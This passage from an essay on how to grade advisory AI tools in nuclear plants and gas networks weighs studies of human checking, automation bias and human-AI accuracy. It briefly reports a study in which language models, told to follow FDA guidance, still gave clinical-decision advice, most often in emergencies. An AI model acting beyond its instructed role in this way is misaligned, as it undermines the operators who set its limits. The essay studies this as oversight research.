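The controllers can stop a wrong judgement. If the program is wrong about 20 alarms in 1,000 and operates the valves itself, all 20 mistakes reach the pipeline. If controllers decide and catch only a quarter of the mistakes, 15 reach it. So even a mediocre check is better than none, provided the controllers don't reject many correct judgements. But this only compares the program advising with the program acting alone. To find out whether the advice is safe, the company would have to compare the controllers with and without the program, because without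 it they might have got only ten of the 1,000 alarms wrong.

Failures also unfold more slowly when a person has to act on the AI's advice, which is a large part of why CNSC, ONR and NRC treat AI that advises differently from AI that acts. The delay helps only if someone uses it to look for the mistake. The control room at Marshall had more than 17 hours and did not find its mistake.

Using an untested system only for advice at first lets its operators record how often it is wrong. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Craig Primer of Idaho National Laboratory compares the nuclear industry's current AI to a car's collision warning, and says AI could eventually be used directly as a control, like the brakes. A driver can learn how often the warnings are wrong at fairly little risk. The gas company would need about 3,000 alarms without a dangerous error to be 95% confident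 that the true rate of such errors was below one in 1,000. It would also need to establish the right answer for each alarm independently, since the controllers' agreement with the system would be weak evidence that it was right.

Inspectors and specialist engineers are scarce, and tiers are meant to direct their effort to the systems that could do the most damage. This makes sense only if controllers' checking limits the damage that bad advice can do. Otherwise, inspectors are focusing on the wrong systems.

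Lastly, a named controller remains answerable for the decision about the valve. Anyone harmed by the decision can find out who made it, and the controller has a reason to be careful. This is fair only if the controller had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

These arguments hold even if the check is imperfect, so together they make a strong case for withholding control of the valve at first. They give weaker grounds for treating the display differently from the recommendation, since a controller decides in both cases and has about as much time. They also don't justify testing the display less thoroughly. The advisory period is supposed to produce a record, so a company that skips the testing because the program only advises loses much of the period's benefit.

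### Influence without authority

One objection is that a tier based on authority leaves out how much a tool changes people's decisions. Document assistants usually get the lightest restrictions, partly because users can open the sources they cite. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such an assistant with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

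The assistant raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, so the assistant changed the outcome in about 18% of cases.

The citations did not protect the physicians as one might hope. When a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician's own reading of the sources made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the assistant's sources | Physicians who kept their right answer |
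|---|---|
| No source supported the wrong answer | 23 of 25 |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 |

Chanda and colleagues did not assign these views at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, these physicians checked the sources, as careful users are supposed to, and in 15 cases gave up a right answer for a wrong one that a source seemed to support. An engineer who opens a cited maintenance record could make the same mistake if the record describes a similar pump with a different fault.

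Defenders of the tiers can reply that authority is much easier to inspect than influence, and stays the same until someone changes what the software connects to. Influence varies with the user, the question and the shift, and nobody can measure it until people have used the tool. This is a good reason to keep authority as one criterion, especially since the lack of a connection rules out some accidents, but not to make it the only one. A large vendor or an industry body could measure influence with an experiment like Chanda and colleagues', which needed only a few dozen professionals and some questions with known answers.

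### From search to advice without a formal change

A tier describes a tool at the time someone classified it. In January an engineer might ask a document assistant for the manual of a cooling pump, in March what usually causes this kind of vibration, and in June whether the pump can run until the next outage. The engineer's use of the assistant has gone from search to diagnosis to recommendation, but the software is the same and nobody has filed a change.

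The developers of NIVA plan to add troubleshooting as a separate assistant, which gives plants an obvious time to review it. There is no such time when people gradually start asking an assistant different kinds of questions. A similar shift seems to be happening in medicine. Language models are not intended for clinical decisions, but Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that health workers increasingly use them for such decisions.

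Telling a model to stay within its role may not be enough. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular language models to comply with the US regulator's guidance. The models still readily gave advice of the kind that would make software a medical device. According to Penn LDI, they did so most often in simulated emergencies, when a user would have the least time to question the advice. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a plant should test that before relying on it.

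One reply is that plants can control drift, since they already manage changes to equipment and procedures. A plant could limit an assistant to returning passages instead of writing answers. It could also review a sample of the questions staff ask, which would take perhaps a day. If the share of questions asking for a diagnosis or an action rose from 2% in January to 10% in June, a reviewer who read 200 random questions from each month would expect to find about four in January and 20 in June. Strict limits may also push staff towards a public chatbot, where the plant has no record of what they ask. Drift is therefore a reason to reclassify tools from time to time, but it doesn't show that classifying them is pointless.

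### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures that they could only partly control. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas here the human operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. No certificate covers how well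 the pilot and the autopilot work together, so when they fail together, only the pilot can officially count as having malfunctioned.

Advisory tiers could have a similar effect. If a plant classes an AI diagnosis as mere information, a wrong repair based on it is officially the engineer's mistake, even if the plant allowed only ten minutes for a check that takes an hour.

The argument has limits. Elish chose a few famous accidents and studied how the public and the press assigned blame, rather than legal liability. The automation in those cases also controlled equipment, whereas an engineer with an advisory tool fully controls the repair and mainly lacks control over the information. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The blame fell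 on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. If a wrong AI diagnosis comes to light slowly, the blame might likewise fall on the tool's manufacturer.

The strongest answer to Elish's concern is that someone has to be accountable, and that an engineer without responsibility might check less. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot be held accountable. But it is unclear how much a statement of responsibility improves checking. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) tested this in an experiment with 96 physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2, and could then revise their own.

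| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician bears all of it | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders when the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The drop in the group with shared responsibility could be due to chance, but the gain from the reminders probably was not. The experiment had 24 physicians in each group and no real patients, so it is weak evidence about the effect of real liability. The physicians who were told nothing may also have assumed that they were fully responsible, which would explain why telling others this made no difference. If the result carries over to plants, an engineer's signature on a form adds less protection than a prompt to reconsider when the engineer and the AI disagree. Managers who decide how long a check may take should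 be accountable for that decision.

### When the AI is better than the person

Keeping a person between the AI and the equipment can make results worse if the AI is the better judge. The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (Hedges' *g* = −0.23) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

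That average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One team's experiments, all with the same design, illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

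Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and uses software agents to find and analyse new experiments. In the October 2026 results, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall is based on 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis cannot show that the division of labour was the reason.

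Individual studies mostly agree, with some signs that better design can close the gap between people using AI and AI alone. In an earlier trial, physicians with an ordinary language model did significantly worse than the model alone. Everett and colleagues used the same cases but added a comparison of the physician's reasoning with the AI's, and their physicians did not score significantly below the AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that people with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

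In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the counts imply that the AI assistant was right in 87.5% of cases, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. Physicians kept 31 right answers when the assistant was wrong and 61 wrong answers when it was right. On those numbers, a human check would be worth having only if the average assistant error it prevented did roughly twice as much harm as the average physician error it left in place.

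The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes evidence in the other direction. In an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making different errors, which cancel out. The errors can cancel only if the people haven't already adopted the AI's answer, so the result favours collecting the two judgements separately.

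The evidence for letting AI work alone is thinner in nuclear plants. Ahmad Al Rashdan of Idaho National Laboratory told Reuters Events that a program for sorting staff reports about plant problems "outperformed the human every time", but the article gives no figures. Leaving a task to people can also harm them directly. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. The small risk that the AI damages the container may be worth accepting because workers receive a lower dose of radiation.

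A supporter of restriction can answer that average accuracy on questions with known answers is a poor guide to performance on a fault nobody has seen before. An AI system is most likely to fail on such faults, and mistakes there may do the most harm. A plant also doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI will judge better, whereas researchers can pick the better one after the experiment. This answer is convincing for rare faults in safety equipment but much less so for sorting reports, where the cases are frequent, mistakes are usually reversible, and a plant could compare the AI with its own staff within a few months.

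### Four other ways to grade a tool

A plant could grade advisory tools by the consequences of a wrong decision, by the time and means available to verify the output, by how much the tools measurably influence decisions, or by how well people and AI perform together. Suppose each method is used to grade three tools. A document assistant answers questions about a pump that cools a reactor after a shutdown, a troubleshooting adviser suggests what is wrong with the same pump and what to do, and the alarm ranker works on the gas network. Engineers have a day to decide about the pump, while the gas controller has ten minutes for 60 alarms.

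Grading by consequence is simple, because plants already classify equipment by its importance to safety and the grade doesn't depend on people's habits. But all three tools would get the top grade here, as would any keyword search that covers the pump. The grade would reflect how much mistakes matter, but not which tool is most likely to cause one.

The US test for clinical software is a precedent for grading AI tools by whether users have the chance to verify the advice, although Covington points out that the regulator has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. A plant could compare how long a proper check takes with the time available. The gas controller has ten seconds per alarm, which is too little for a one-minute check of each, since that would take an hour in total. Engineers can test the parts that the troubleshooting adviser suspects before they order a repair. The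 document assistant falls in between, because users can follow its citations to find misquoted passages but not missing records. This method grades only the opportunity to check, and people may not use it.

The EU exemption does not require a plant to measure how much AI advice influences decisions, but a plant could do so in a trial with planted errors and a control group. High influence isn't bad in itself, because correct advice should change decisions. Chanda and colleagues therefore measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. Physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had initially been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had initially been right.

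Joint performance combines the good and bad effects. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that cases are equally hard whether the tool is right or wrong.

| | Document assistant | Alarm ranker | Troubleshooting adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions without the tool | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions when the tool is right | 4% | 8% | 8% |
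| Wrong decisions when the tool is wrong | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Wrong decisions overall with the tool | 5.3% | 10.6% | 10.7% |

With these results, the plant might assign the following levels of scrutiny.

| Basis for the grade | Document assistant | Alarm ranker | Troubleshooting adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Low: it informs | Low: it informs | Medium: it recommends |
| Consequence | High: the pump cools the reactor | High: a leak could ignite | High: the pump cools the reactor |
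| Time and means to verify | Medium: missing records are hard to notice | High: ten seconds per alarm | Low: a day, and engineers can test the pump |
| Measured influence | Medium: wrong output adds 20 percentage points of error | High: it adds 50 points | Medium: it adds 15 points |
| Joint performance | Low: errors nearly halve | High: no improvement | Low: errors nearly halve |

The alarm ranker has the lowest grade under authority and the highest under every other criterion. The troubleshooting adviser has the highest grade under authority, but a favorable one for whether engineers can verify its advice. Different trial results could change the last two rows, but the verification grades depend only on how much time people have and what they can check.

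Joint performance is the most direct measure, but it can mislead a plant that looks only at the improvement. The adviser nearly halves the number of errors, but more than one in ten decisions about a pump the plant may badly need are still wrong. A plant would have to consider both how many errors remain and what their consequences are.

The effect also takes many decisions to measure. To detect a fall from 10% to 5.3% reliably, researchers would need about 500 decisions with the tool and 500 without it, all with known answers. For the ranker, they would need around 40,000 of each to tell 10.6% from 10%, so in practice the plant would learn only that the ranker had no clear benefit.

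A plant can judge consequences and the time to verify before it buys a tool, but it needs a trial to measure influence and joint performance. It could therefore set a starting grade based on consequences and the time to verify, then adjust the grade after the trial. After a major update to the model, the tool would return to its starting grade until the plant had tested it again.
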